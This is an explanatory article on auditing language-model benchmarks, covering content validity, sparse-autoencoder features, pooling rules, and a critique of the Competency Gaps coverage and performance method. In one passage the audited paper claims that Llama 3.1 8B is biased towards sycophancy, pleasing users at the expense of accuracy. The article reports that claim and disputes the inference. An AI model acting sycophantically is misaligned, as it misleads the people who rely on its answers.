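# What AI benchmarks actually exercise: auditing test sets with sparse features and embeddings

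## What it means for a test set to exercise an ability

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. They usually report the result as one number, such as the percentage of correct answers, and label it with the name of an ability, like mathematical reasoning or honesty. Auditing a test set means examining the questions to see how much of that ability they test. People have long done this by reading the questions or sorting them by topic. Newer methods run the text through a language model and analyse the numbers it computes internally, which lets an auditor describe a large test set along thousands of dimensions at once.

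A single score is an average over the questions the builders collected, and it can hide large differences between topics. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems in seven topics. With the best of the text prompts they tried, the model solved 54% of the problems overall, but only 27% in intermediate algebra, its lowest topic, and 74% in pre-algebra, its highest. With no change in ability, the same model would score about 65% on a test with four pre-algebra problems for every intermediate algebra problem, and about 36% if those proportions were reversed. Later models do far better, but the same arithmetic applies to their scores.

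Harder material shows the same spread. In *MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics for systems that write computer-checkable proofs, one system solved 70 of 320 problems, or 22%. It solved 7 of the 10 in number theory and 1 of the 25 in functional analysis. (With only ten problems, the number-theory figure is itself shaky.)

Topic headings help, but they are coarse. Didolkar and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the skill that each of MATH's 7,500 training problems required. It produced about 5,000 names, which it merged into 117 broader ones. There is no reason to think that 7, 117 or 5,000 is the true number of skills in MATH. An auditor has to choose how finely to divide the skills, and a test set that looks evenly spread over seven topics may look uneven over 117 skills.

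### Items, constructs and content validity

An *item* is one question, prompt or task in a benchmark. A *construct* is the ability or tendency that the benchmark's builders say it measures. Items can easily fail to measure the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that this matters because someone who wants a model to file taxes or teach children needs it to do mathematics, and a benchmark score is useful only as evidence that it can.

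Psychologists faced this problem first, since nobody can observe a personality trait directly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises what they learned in a primer for tests of people who work with AI. On the modern account, validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. The 54% on MATH may be good evidence of ability on similar competition problems but poor evidence of mathematical ability in general.

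*Content validity* is the degree to which a test's items represent all the important parts of its construct. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose scheme Peh and colleagues follow, named two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. *Construct under-representation* means that the test leaves out part of the construct, as a mathematics test without geometry would. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores depend on something outside the construct. For example, if the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a model that has learned this pattern scores higher without being any better at the subject.

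*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time while covering too little of its construct, so repeating the measurement does not expose the gap. Finding it requires comparing the items with an account of what the construct includes. *Position* (2025), which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, assigns that comparison to people who know the subject. Few of them have time to read fourteen thousand questions, which gives automated audits a practical use.

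### How researchers choose their items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how language-model benchmarks define and test what they claim to measure. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts then answered a fixed list of questions about how each paper defined its construct, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what it claimed. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages should be treated as approximate.

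The review treats the items of a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set that its builders could have used, so what a score can support depends on how they chose the sample. Builders used only readily available items (convenience sampling) in 12.3% of cases, and another 27.0% relied partly on this method. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a set they had defined. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks came from real programming work could count.

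Convenient source material can make a benchmark misleading because it has regularities that the benchmark's builders did not choose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A benchmark that reuses AIME problems will also have those easy numbers, and its scores will not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

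From the review comes a checklist under eight headings. It asks builders to

- define the construct;
- measure that and nothing else;
- assemble a representative set of items;
- state the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for contamination, which occurs when test items turn up in a model's training data;
- compare models with proper statistics;
- analyse errors;
- justify the claim that the benchmark is valid.

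The advice for getting representative items is to sample at random or by strata (dividing the space into parts and drawing from each), check the quality of every item, and include variations that language models are known to be sensitive to, such as rewordings. A small set built this way can support a claim better than a large, carelessly drawn one.

The advice is sound, but sampling evenly from a space of problems requires a description of that space, which builders rarely have. No complete list of mathematical problems exists, for example. In practice an auditor picks a reference set to stand in for the space, such as a taxonomy of skills, a list of concepts extracted from a model, or a log of what users ask. *Coverage* is how much of that set the test items touch, so how meaningful a coverage figure is depends on the set chosen. The review could not provide coverage figures because its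 experts coded what papers reported about their benchmarks and did not map the items themselves.

### Four senses of "exercise"

Suppose a test item reads, "A football club sells 40 tickets at 12 pounds each. How much money does it take?" Whether this item exercises multiplication or knowledge of football depends on which of four things we mean by "exercise".

The weakest sense is *mention*, where the text contains a word such as "football", which a word search can find without any model. The next is *representation*, where something in a model's internal state tracks football, money, or the need to multiply as it reads the item. *Use* is stronger because that internal state must also contribute to the answer. We would expect a model to reach 480 whether the club plays football or chess, and to fail if something disturbed its multiplication. The last sense, *score dependence*, concerns results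 across many items or models. If every model tested can multiply 40 by 12, multiplication explains none of the differences between their scores, even though they all use it. The differences might come from whether a model prints its answer in the required form. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format, which can be a difficulty of its own.

A network can represent a value without using it to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three intermediate values: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. It outputs only the second. Given 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The network encodes the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but deleting that value would not change the output.

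Larger networks behave in a similar way. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property off a model's internal state. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could recover a property with high accuracy even when the artificial tasks used in the experiments did not require it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied three current models. They compared the direction in a model's internal state that best detects truthfulness or positive sentiment with the direction that best pushes the model towards it. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. So when an auditor reports that a test set "activates" some concept, the finding is about what the model represents. Claims that the model uses the concept, or that the concept affects its scores, need further evidence.

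### Activations, embeddings and clusters

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard design each layer adds to the vectors and does not replace them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer $\ell$ as the initial vectors plus everything the layers have added so far:

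$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

The attention part of a layer, $\text{Attn}_k$, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, $\text{MLP}_k$, transforms the vector at each position separately. An *activation* is the vector at a given layer and token. In most current models, an activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the question that follows the word "football" does not affect the activation at that word.

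A *dense embedding* compresses a whole text into one vector. The model that produces it has learned to place texts of similar meaning close together. Analysts usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The individual dimensions of an embedding have no readable meaning, so the vectors can show that two items are close but not why.

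*Clustering* sorts items into groups by such distances. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups and the program places a centre for each at random. It then assigns every item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The groups have no names, so somebody has to read a few items from each to see what they have in common. The groups also depend on which items are close together in the embedding. The ticket problem might be grouped with a history question about football clubs when the auditor wanted it with other multiplication problems. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, make this lack of control over what counts as similar their main criticism of dense embeddings.

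### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a *feature* (many papers say "latent" or "concept"). SAEs are based on the hypothesis that language models store many more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, it should be possible to work out which ones.

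The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and produces a vector $z$ with one number for every feature in the dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ come from training. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation:

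$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The reconstructed activation is a fixed offset plus the sum of these directions, each weighted by how active its feature is.

With a large enough dictionary, rebuilding alone would be easy and would teach nobody anything, because the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features. The constraint on $z$ does the useful work. In the standard version, training minimises

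$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the values in $z$, scaled by $\lambda$, and it pushes training towards activating fewer features. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that this count provides no usable gradient for training. Penalising the sum also shrinks the values of features that are present. Newer designs avoid this. A top-k SAE keeps the *k* largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero.

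Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features, attached to layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used Llama only as a *reader model*, to read and encode texts, some of which other models had written.

Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To write a *feature label*, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, and ask what the activating phrases have in common. The answer, for example "mentions of dogs", becomes the label. Other pipelines choose their examples differently and also test the label. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) bases each label on the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and five more from across the activation range, then scores the label on fourteen new passages, two of them random.

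A feature's label is a guess based on a handful of examples, and it describes what the feature responds to. The feature's effect on the model's output is often different. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 215 features with reliable descriptions of both and found that the two descriptions expressed different concepts in 70.7% of them. One feature, for instance, responds to tourism, but amplifying it made the model more likely to produce names such as Malibu and Puglia. Barez and colleagues define "feature" more strictly, as a structure that also has a causal effect on behaviour. A dictionary entry is not guaranteed to have such an effect. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that better scores on the usual quality measures do not reliably lead to better practical performance.

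### From tokens to items

An SAE produces feature values for each token, but auditing a test set requires describing whole items. *Pooling* combines a feature's values across an item's tokens into one value, and the choice of pooling rule can change what the item appears to be about.

Take an invented question of four tokens, "Is 91 prime ?", and an SAE with only three features. Suppose the encoder gives these values:

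| Feature label | Is | 91 | prime | ? | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit numbers | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **8** | 0 |
| Primes and divisibility | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 6 | **6** |
| Yes-or-no questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 |

The maximum ranks the two-digit-number feature first for this item. The mean ranks the yes-or-no form first, because that feature is mildly active throughout. At the last token, primes and divisibility rank highest and the number feature is zero. An auditor who counted a feature as present whenever its value exceeded zero would record two-digit numbers as covered under the first two rules and missing under the third, even though the item and the SAE are the same.

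Length also affects the mean. Adding forty tokens of background story before the question, none of which activate the number feature, lowers the feature's mean from 2 to about 0.18 but leaves its maximum at 8. The mean therefore understates anything brief, which in a long word problem may include the one phrase that makes the problem hard. The maximum overstates stray activations, since a single one in a long item counts as much as a sustained theme.

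Published audits use different rules. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean, so that long items do not dominate the totals. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to select training examples, takes the last token because only that token can draw on the whole text. It found the last token slightly better than the mean, by 4.18 to 3.68 on a combined score.

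Comparisons of pooling rules on raw activations have given mixed results. Sadeghi and Becker detected truthfulness and sentiment better from the last token than from the maximum in all three models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored texts for environmental, social and governance content, and found that the last token did best on the environmental task and the maximum did best on the other two. None of these comparisons tested how the pooling rule changes a benchmark's coverage figures, so a figure that holds under only one rule is suspect.

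Researchers also disagree about where to look for evidence of what a test set exercises. Some measure coverage using the features of the model under test, reasoning that those are the concepts the model has available when it processes an item. Others treat the audit as an analysis of text, for which any capable reader model will do, whether or not anyone plans to test that model. A third group accepts only answers and interventions as evidence. These interventions include ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a model to see what its performance depends on.

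## The view that coverage should be read from the tested model's own features

If a model has a feature for legal obligation and no item in a benchmark activates it, the benchmark score gives no evidence of how that model handles legal obligation, even if some items seem to a human reader to cover it. This is the main argument for measuring coverage with the tested model's own features.

The most developed version of this view is Competency Gaps, a method that Bohacek and colleagues released in December 2025, revised in June 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) starts from a similar idea, treating the features a benchmark activates as a fingerprint of what it probes. Competency Gaps identifies two kinds of weakness. A *benchmark gap* is a feature that the items activate too little or not at all. A *model gap* is a feature that tends to be active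 on items the model gets wrong.

### How the method computes coverage and performance

The auditor runs each item through the model and passes the activations from one layer through an SAE. If item $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, and $z_{ij}^{(c)}$ is the value of feature $c$ at token $j$, then the item's activation score for that feature is the mean over its tokens:

$$a(i,c) = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i} z_{ij}^{(c)}$$

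Adding these scores over all the items in benchmark $b$ gives the feature's total. Coverage is that total divided by the average total of all $K$ features in the dictionary:

$$\chi_{\text{bench}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} a(i,c)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in b} a(i,c')}$$

A feature with a coverage of 1 is as active as the average feature in the same benchmark. A feature is underrepresented if its coverage is below 1, overrepresented if it is above 1, and missing if it is 0.

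For performance, let $m_b(i)$ be the benchmark's own score for the model's answer to item $i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method averages these scores, giving more weight to the items on which the feature is more active:

$$\chi_{\text{model}}^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} m_b(i)\,a(i,c)}{\sum_{i \in b} a(i,c)}$$

Take an invented benchmark of two items and a dictionary of four features. The model gets the first item right and the second wrong.

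| Feature | Item 1 (score 1) | Item 2 (score 0) | Total | Coverage | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The four totals average 0.25, so the coverage of feature A is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2 and the coverage of feature B is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. The performance figure for A is (1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25. This is well below the model's overall accuracy of 0.5 because A is three times as active on the item the model got wrong as on the item it got right. Features C and D have no performance figure because neither item activates them.

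Coverage always averages 1 over the dictionary, so raising it for one feature means lowering it for others. It also doesn't account for repetition, so copying every item in the benchmark ten times would leave all the coverage figures unchanged.

One advantage of the method is that the same dictionary works for every benchmark. An SAE can describe a mathematics test and a test of social reasoning with the same features, whereas topic headings written for the first wouldn't help describe the second. Bohacek and colleagues could therefore combine each feature's figures from individual benchmarks into one figure for a whole suite.

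### What the audits found

The main study used ten benchmarks and five models. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. All five are small and well behind the current frontier. The method needs a model's activations and a dictionary learned from them, so outside auditors cannot apply it to models whose developers keep the weights private.

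Two of the benchmarks concern facts: Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and a summarisation test from the company Vectara. GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH cover mathematics. AGI Eval, LogicBench, Social IQA and WinoGrande test different kinds of reasoning, and BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias.

The fullest results are for Llama 3.1 8B. Its SAE comes from the interpretability company Goodfire and uses activations from layer 19 of the model. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports an average of 91 active features per token. Across the whole suite, a few features had coverage far above the average, and most were well below it. The features with the highest coverage included ones for the start of a new conversation, step-by-step mathematical explanations, and discussions of English football. Those near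 the bottom included features for keeping professional boundaries in roleplay and for talking about the user's own messages.

The skew alone is weak evidence of a flaw, because in almost any collection of text a few features are common and most are rare. The common ones pull up the average, leaving the rest below 1. Even a perfectly representative sample of ordinary prose would have thousands of "underrepresented" features.

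Missing features are easier to interpret, because a feature that never activates is missing whatever the average is. The ten benchmarks together never activated 314 features, about 1% of the dictionary, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Individually, every benchmark except Vectara missed at least 30% of the features.

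The number of features a benchmark misses depends partly on how much text it contains. At 91 active features per token, a 500-token article has about 45,500 feature activations, and a 25-token sentence has about 2,300. In Vectara's test, models summarise around a thousand documents, many of them news articles, while a WinoGrande item is a sentence or two. Vectara would therefore probably miss fewer features than WinoGrande even if its subject matter were no broader. Drawing the same number of tokens from each benchmark would make the comparison fairer.

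Which features can be missing also depends on the data used to train the SAE. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and language models, in which assistants often refuse, apologise and ask for details. Exam questions seldom contain these behaviours, so the features for them unsurprisingly top the list of absences. These features are also more likely to be active while a model writes a reply than while it reads a question. In a separate analysis of Chatbot Arena, a service where people vote between two models' answers, Bohacek and colleagues encoded the replies as well as the prompts. Even with the replies included, the feature "The assistant should reject inappropriate or NSFW requests" was among the least covered.

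The audit also can't identify a topic as missing if the features for that topic were removed from the dictionary. Goodfire removed features it considered toxic before releasing the SAE. Its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that these features and those that were never active made up about 30% of the original set. If a safety benchmark left out graphic descriptions of crime, the audit might have no feature left to detect the omission.

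#### Which absences matter

Some features missing from a benchmark are irrelevant to it, as compliance law is to a grade-school arithmetic test. To find the missing features that matter, Bohacek and colleagues first listed all the features missing from a benchmark. They then gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a definition of the benchmark and asked which of those features were critical to it. They reported selected examples from three benchmarks.

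| Benchmark | Intended subject | Missing features that the language model picked out |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Eval | Reasoning in exams written for people | Thorough and objective assessment of evidence; careful qualification of complex topics |
| LogicBench | Logical reasoning in everyday language | Explaining how different factors relate; mathematical and logical concepts in several languages |
| Social IQA | Common sense about social situations | A speaker defending planned actions; instructions on how someone should behave |

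The AGI Eval example is persuasive, since weighing evidence belongs in any broad test of reasoning. The LogicBench examples are less persuasive. A feature for logical concepts in several languages matters only if the benchmark's builders meant to test more than English. The other feature is for *explaining* how things relate, and a model might work out how they relate without this feature being active when it reads the question. Gemini judged relevance from the feature labels, so it could not distinguish a missing skill from a missing style of writing.

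A larger exercise of the same kind makes the 30% figure less alarming. Gemini marked each of 45,199 labelled Llama features as relevant to a benchmark if activating it would plausibly help or hurt accuracy. It marked 34.5% as relevant to Vectara, 11.2% to MATH and 4.9% to WinoGrande. By that standard, any of these benchmarks could miss 60% of the dictionary and still cover every feature relevant to it. The share of *relevant* features that a benchmark misses would come closer to measuring content validity. Bohacek and colleagues released the annotations so that others can compute this share, but based their main results on the full dictionary to avoid introducing biases from Gemini's filtering.

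#### Gaps in SWE-Bench and MMLU

The most convincing benchmark gaps are in the appendices, where the authors checked the feature-based results by other means. They used Qwen3-4B to audit SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in twelve open-source Python projects. Web development, data plots and code testing had high coverage, which fits the presence of projects such as django, matplotlib and pytest. Coverage of compilation and computer security was among the lowest. None of the twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool, so a high score on SWE-Bench is poor evidence of skill in either area.

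In MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, the team looked for pairs of features that rarely occurred together. One pair joined historical events with Saudi Arabia and the Middle East, which suggested the Arab Spring. Another joined Cuba with invasions and military conflict, which suggested the Cuban Missile Crisis. They report that a keyword search and a manual review found no question on either event.

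A keyword search needs no SAE, but someone has to think of the keyword first, and here the idea came from the features. The drawback is that someone then has to sort through the ideas. The Qwen dictionary has more than 159,000 features, which make over twelve billion pairs. Most of those pairs won't appear together in any of the 14,000 questions, and somebody had to recognise two of the missing pairs as famous events. No exam covers all of modern history, so two absent events are a small flaw unless they belong to a wider pattern.

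Other entries in the appendices are hard to believe if their labels are accurate. "History articles" and "Medical studies and patients" are among the least covered features in MMLU, which has several history subjects and a professional medicine section built largely on patient cases. For DeepSeek's model, a feature labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" is missing from the entire ten-benchmark suite, which includes MATH and its trigonometry problems. Perhaps these features respond to something narrower than their labels suggest, such as the layout of a journal article or the style of a long worked solution. A feature's absence is therefore a reason to check the test items themselves. The SWE-Bench and MMLU findings are credible because they were checked in this way.

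### Why not use text embeddings?

Bohacek and colleagues give two reasons for describing test items with SAE features rather than an ordinary embedding model. An external embedding is separate from the model under evaluation, so the gaps it reveals may not correspond to anything that model represents. Its dimensions also have no readable meaning, unlike SAE features.

The second reason is good, but it favours SAEs in general, and an SAE trained on another model would serve just as well. *Less is Enough* (2026) supports this in its work on a related problem, choosing training data. It measures diversity directly as coverage of SAE features and treats embedding distances as only a proxy, yet it uses one shared feature space for several model families and presents that transfer as an advantage.

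So the case for the tested model's own features rests on the first reason. Some information about an item depends on which model processes it. *Learning More from Less* (2026), which uses models' internal states to shrink benchmarks, cites work showing that these states often predict a question's difficulty for a particular model better than the model's own stated judgement does. Two models may process the same problem differently, and only their activations could reveal it. A developer who finds a neglected feature in their own model can also amplify or suppress it to see what happens, which is impossible with a dimension taken from another system.

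This approach can find gaps only among concepts the tested model already represents, a limit that Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has never learned anything about Welsh grammar, its dictionary will have no feature for it, and the audit will find no gap in a language test without a single Welsh item, even though a good test should expose that ignorance. The features of a second model that knows Welsh would reveal the omission, so the same test set could be adequate by one model's features and deficient by another's. Content validity compares the items with the construct, and a construct such as competence in European languages does not depend on what a particular model knows.

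Their own results also weaken the case for model-specific features. When they repeated the Llama analysis with Gemma's SAE, they found similar broad themes. They concluded that a model's own SAE is not strictly necessary, though they still expect it to be more precise.

### Features that are strong in any text

The coverage formula compares a feature with the other features in the same benchmark, not with its own usual level in ordinary text. A feature that is strong everywhere will therefore look overrepresented in every benchmark, even if the items contain nothing unusual.

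Such features are common. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and Google's published SAEs for it, the same family that Bohacek and colleagues used for their Gemma results. Some of these dense features track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence, and others track parts of speech. To test whether dense features were an accident of SAE training, the team took the model's activations, removed the directions that these features span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features, but they did appear when the team removed an equal number of ordinary features instead. The signals that dense features track therefore seem to belong to the model.

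Coverage adds up a feature's activation values, so it depends on how strongly the feature activates as well as how often. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that recurs in SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Its large values, usually between 14.6 and 14.8, always fall on the first token, and it is only weakly active elsewhere. Goodfire notes that the activations at special tokens, such as the one that opens a text, are often very large, and expects the feature values there to be large too.

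This almost certainly explains why the new-conversation marker is at the top of the Llama list, since every text has a beginning. The corresponding top feature in Gemma's SAE is "The start of a document".

A single feature of this kind also distorts the coverage of all the others, because it raises the average in the denominator. Adding a start-of-text feature with a total of 9 to the invented example above brings the average of the five totals to 2, so the new feature's coverage is 4.5. Feature A's coverage falls from 3.2 to 0.4, which changes it from overrepresented to underrepresented even though its activations are the same.

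The distortion should be worst for short items. If the start-of-text feature has a value of 100 at the first token and zero after it, its mean is 10 in a ten-token question but 0.2 in a 500-token article. The published figures fit this pattern. Among the Llama features that a language model matched to "domain knowledge", average coverage was 0.78 on Vectara's long documents and 0.01 on Natural Questions, even though its short questions require knowledge. Long documents also mention more things, so the distortion is only a likely explanation, but that is enough reason not to compare coverage between benchmarks whose items differ greatly in length.

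#### The case of English football

None of the ten benchmarks is about sport, yet a feature for discussions of the English Premier League is one of the most overrepresented in the suite. Bohacek and colleagues attribute both this and the new-conversation marker to how the benchmarks' builders collected their data.

They may well be right about football. Vectara's *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* says that its documents include news articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024) describes that collection as the main source of the 1,006 documents. The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, covers the Premier League constantly. A single benchmark can push a feature up the combined list, since individual features reach very high coverage on Vectara (one matched to domain knowledge stood at 17.71).

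The other possibility is that the feature is strong in all kinds of text and has a misleading label. Sun and colleagues found dense features in Gemma's middle layers that seem to take on a different meaning in each text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team amplified such features, and a language model classified the resulting text by which of the two meanings it was closer to. The model could not decide in about 2% to 5% of cases when it was given examples from the same passage, but this rose to 53% to 80% with examples from other passages. If an automatic labeller's examples happened to include several football reports, it could give a feature like this a football label, and the feature's coverage would then be high in mathematics and logic as well.

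The formula alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but comparing the feature across benchmarks can. The feature should be strong in Vectara and close to zero in GSM8K and LogicBench if football reports are the cause, but high in all three if it is always strong. Anyone can check this in the web application that Bohacek and colleagues released, which shows each feature's results by benchmark and the items on which it is most active. The football reports are the more likely cause, given how well the source matches the label.

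An auditor could fix this by dividing a feature's mean activation in the benchmark by its mean in a reference collection of text. Suppose a start-of-text feature averages 2.0 in both, while a football feature averages 0.4 in the benchmark and 0.05 in the reference text. The original formula gives the start-of-text feature five times the coverage of the football feature. The new ratios are 1 and 8, so football correctly ranks higher. The auditor would then have to choose the reference text, and the mathematical features of a mathematics test will stand out more against news than against textbooks. Ratios for very rare features would also be unstable, because their denominators are close to zero.

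### Does a low performance figure mean a weak ability?

Llama 3.1 8B performed best on features for programming and helpfulness, such as "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". Some of its lowest performance was on features for politely rejecting inappropriate requests and maintaining professional boundaries. It also did badly on features for dates and cooking times, palindromes, the addition sign and appeals to intuition. Bohacek and colleagues interpret this pattern as a bias towards sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

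The formula doesn't support that reading, because none of the ten benchmarks tests polite refusal. A performance figure for the refusal feature comes from the model's scores on whichever items activated it, perhaps only weakly, and those items tested arithmetic, logic or something else. A low figure means that the model tended to get those items wrong, which could happen even if it were excellent at declining requests.

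The paper's caveats support the same conclusion. Activating a concept does not imply competence in it, and only the benchmark's scores measure capability, while activations divide those scores among features. Some of the paper's results suggest that this division may mean little. On MMLU, one of the worst features for Qwen3-4B was "Punctuation", but trouble with punctuation is unlikely to be why the model fails history questions. On SWE-Bench, one of the worst features was "prepositions".

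#### Hard items

A more likely reason is that some features are active mainly on hard items, a confound that Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy items correctly and 30% of hard ones, regardless of subject. A feature for legal language is equally active on 10 easy items and 30 hard ones, so its performance is

$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.45$$

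A feature for shopping is active on 30 easy items and 10 hard ones, which gives 0.75. The model has no particular weakness in law, but the audit shows a 30-point difference.

Models' activations contain information about how difficult a problem is. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes to predict difficulty ratings from activations. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and 0.81 for programming contests. On GSM8K, where the ratings came from other language models' attempts, the best correlation was 0.58. The probes used whole activations rather than SAE features, so these results do not prove that any feature in the Competency Gaps audit represents difficulty. But they make it quite possible that a feature whose label doesn't mention difficulty, such as long notation or heavy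 punctuation, is partly a sign of a hard problem.

Other models' results can help control for item difficulty. If ten comparable models also fail the items on which the legal feature is active, the items are probably hard. A weakness in law is more plausible if only the audited model fails. An auditor could subtract the other models' average score on item $i$ from $m_b(i)$ before weighting it, so that the figure measures how well the model does given each item's difficulty.

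#### Agreement with other tests

Bohacek and colleagues also compared their model gaps with those found by two other tools, and the results appear to agree closely. One of these tools, AutoDetect, uses language models to write and refine questions that find another model's weak points. It covers 116 categories of skill and found weaknesses in 43 of them for Llama. Competency Gaps recovered 42 of the 43. For Gemma, it recovered all 43.

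However, Competency Gaps also flagged 73 categories for each model in which AutoDetect had found no weakness, bringing the totals to 115 of 116 categories for Llama and all 116 for Gemma. A method that flags almost every category will inevitably recover most of the weaknesses AutoDetect found. The comparison with garak, a toolkit for finding security and safety failures, has the same problem. Competency Gaps recovered all three of garak's gaps for Llama and all nine for Gemma, but it flagged 9 of the 11 categories compared for Llama and all 11 for Gemma. It matched several features to each category, which gave each category many chances to include a weak one. Competency Gaps presents the additional gaps, including more than 8,000 features outside garak's categories for Llama, as weaknesses that the other tools missed. Without a check on the items, these could equally be false alarms.

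#### An experiment on names

One gap did lead to an experiment. A feature labelled "Foreign languages, names" had low performance for Qwen3-4B, so the researchers wrote a LogicBench-style logic problem with two characters. They ran it ten times with the characters unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right in 80% of the runs without names and 30% of the runs with them.

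This is the right kind of follow-up because it changes the suspected cause and observes the answers, but it is very small. The model solved one version in eight of ten runs and the other in three of ten. Chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test), and all twenty runs used versions of a single problem. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of foreign names, since one version had names and the other had none. Running the same problem with Oliver and Jack would show whether the origin of the names matters or whether any names make it harder.

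## The view that the text should be analysed, whichever model reads it

Using the features of one small model, Bohacek and colleagues found that SWE-Bench contains no compiler project and MMLU has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis. These gaps are the same whichever model takes the test, as are each item's words, subject and format. Researchers who treat the dataset itself as the object of study therefore see no need for the tested model's internals, and hold that any tool that reads the items well can be used. Jiang and colleagues describe their work as interpreting data rather than a model, and use one reader model for texts from any source.

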